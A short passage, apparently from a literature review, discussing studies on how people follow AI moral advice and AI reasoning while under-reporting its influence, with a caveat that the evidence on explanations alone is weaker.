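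The same pattern seems to appear outside technical work. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Krügel and colleagues in which people tended to follow ChatGPT's moral advice but underestimated how much it influenced them. In the paper's own experiment, people who saw an AI's reasoning were more satisfied with their answers but reported no difference in cognitive load.

These studies mostly concern the influence of advice, or of advice and arguments together, so they are weaker evidence that people under-report the influence of explanations alone.
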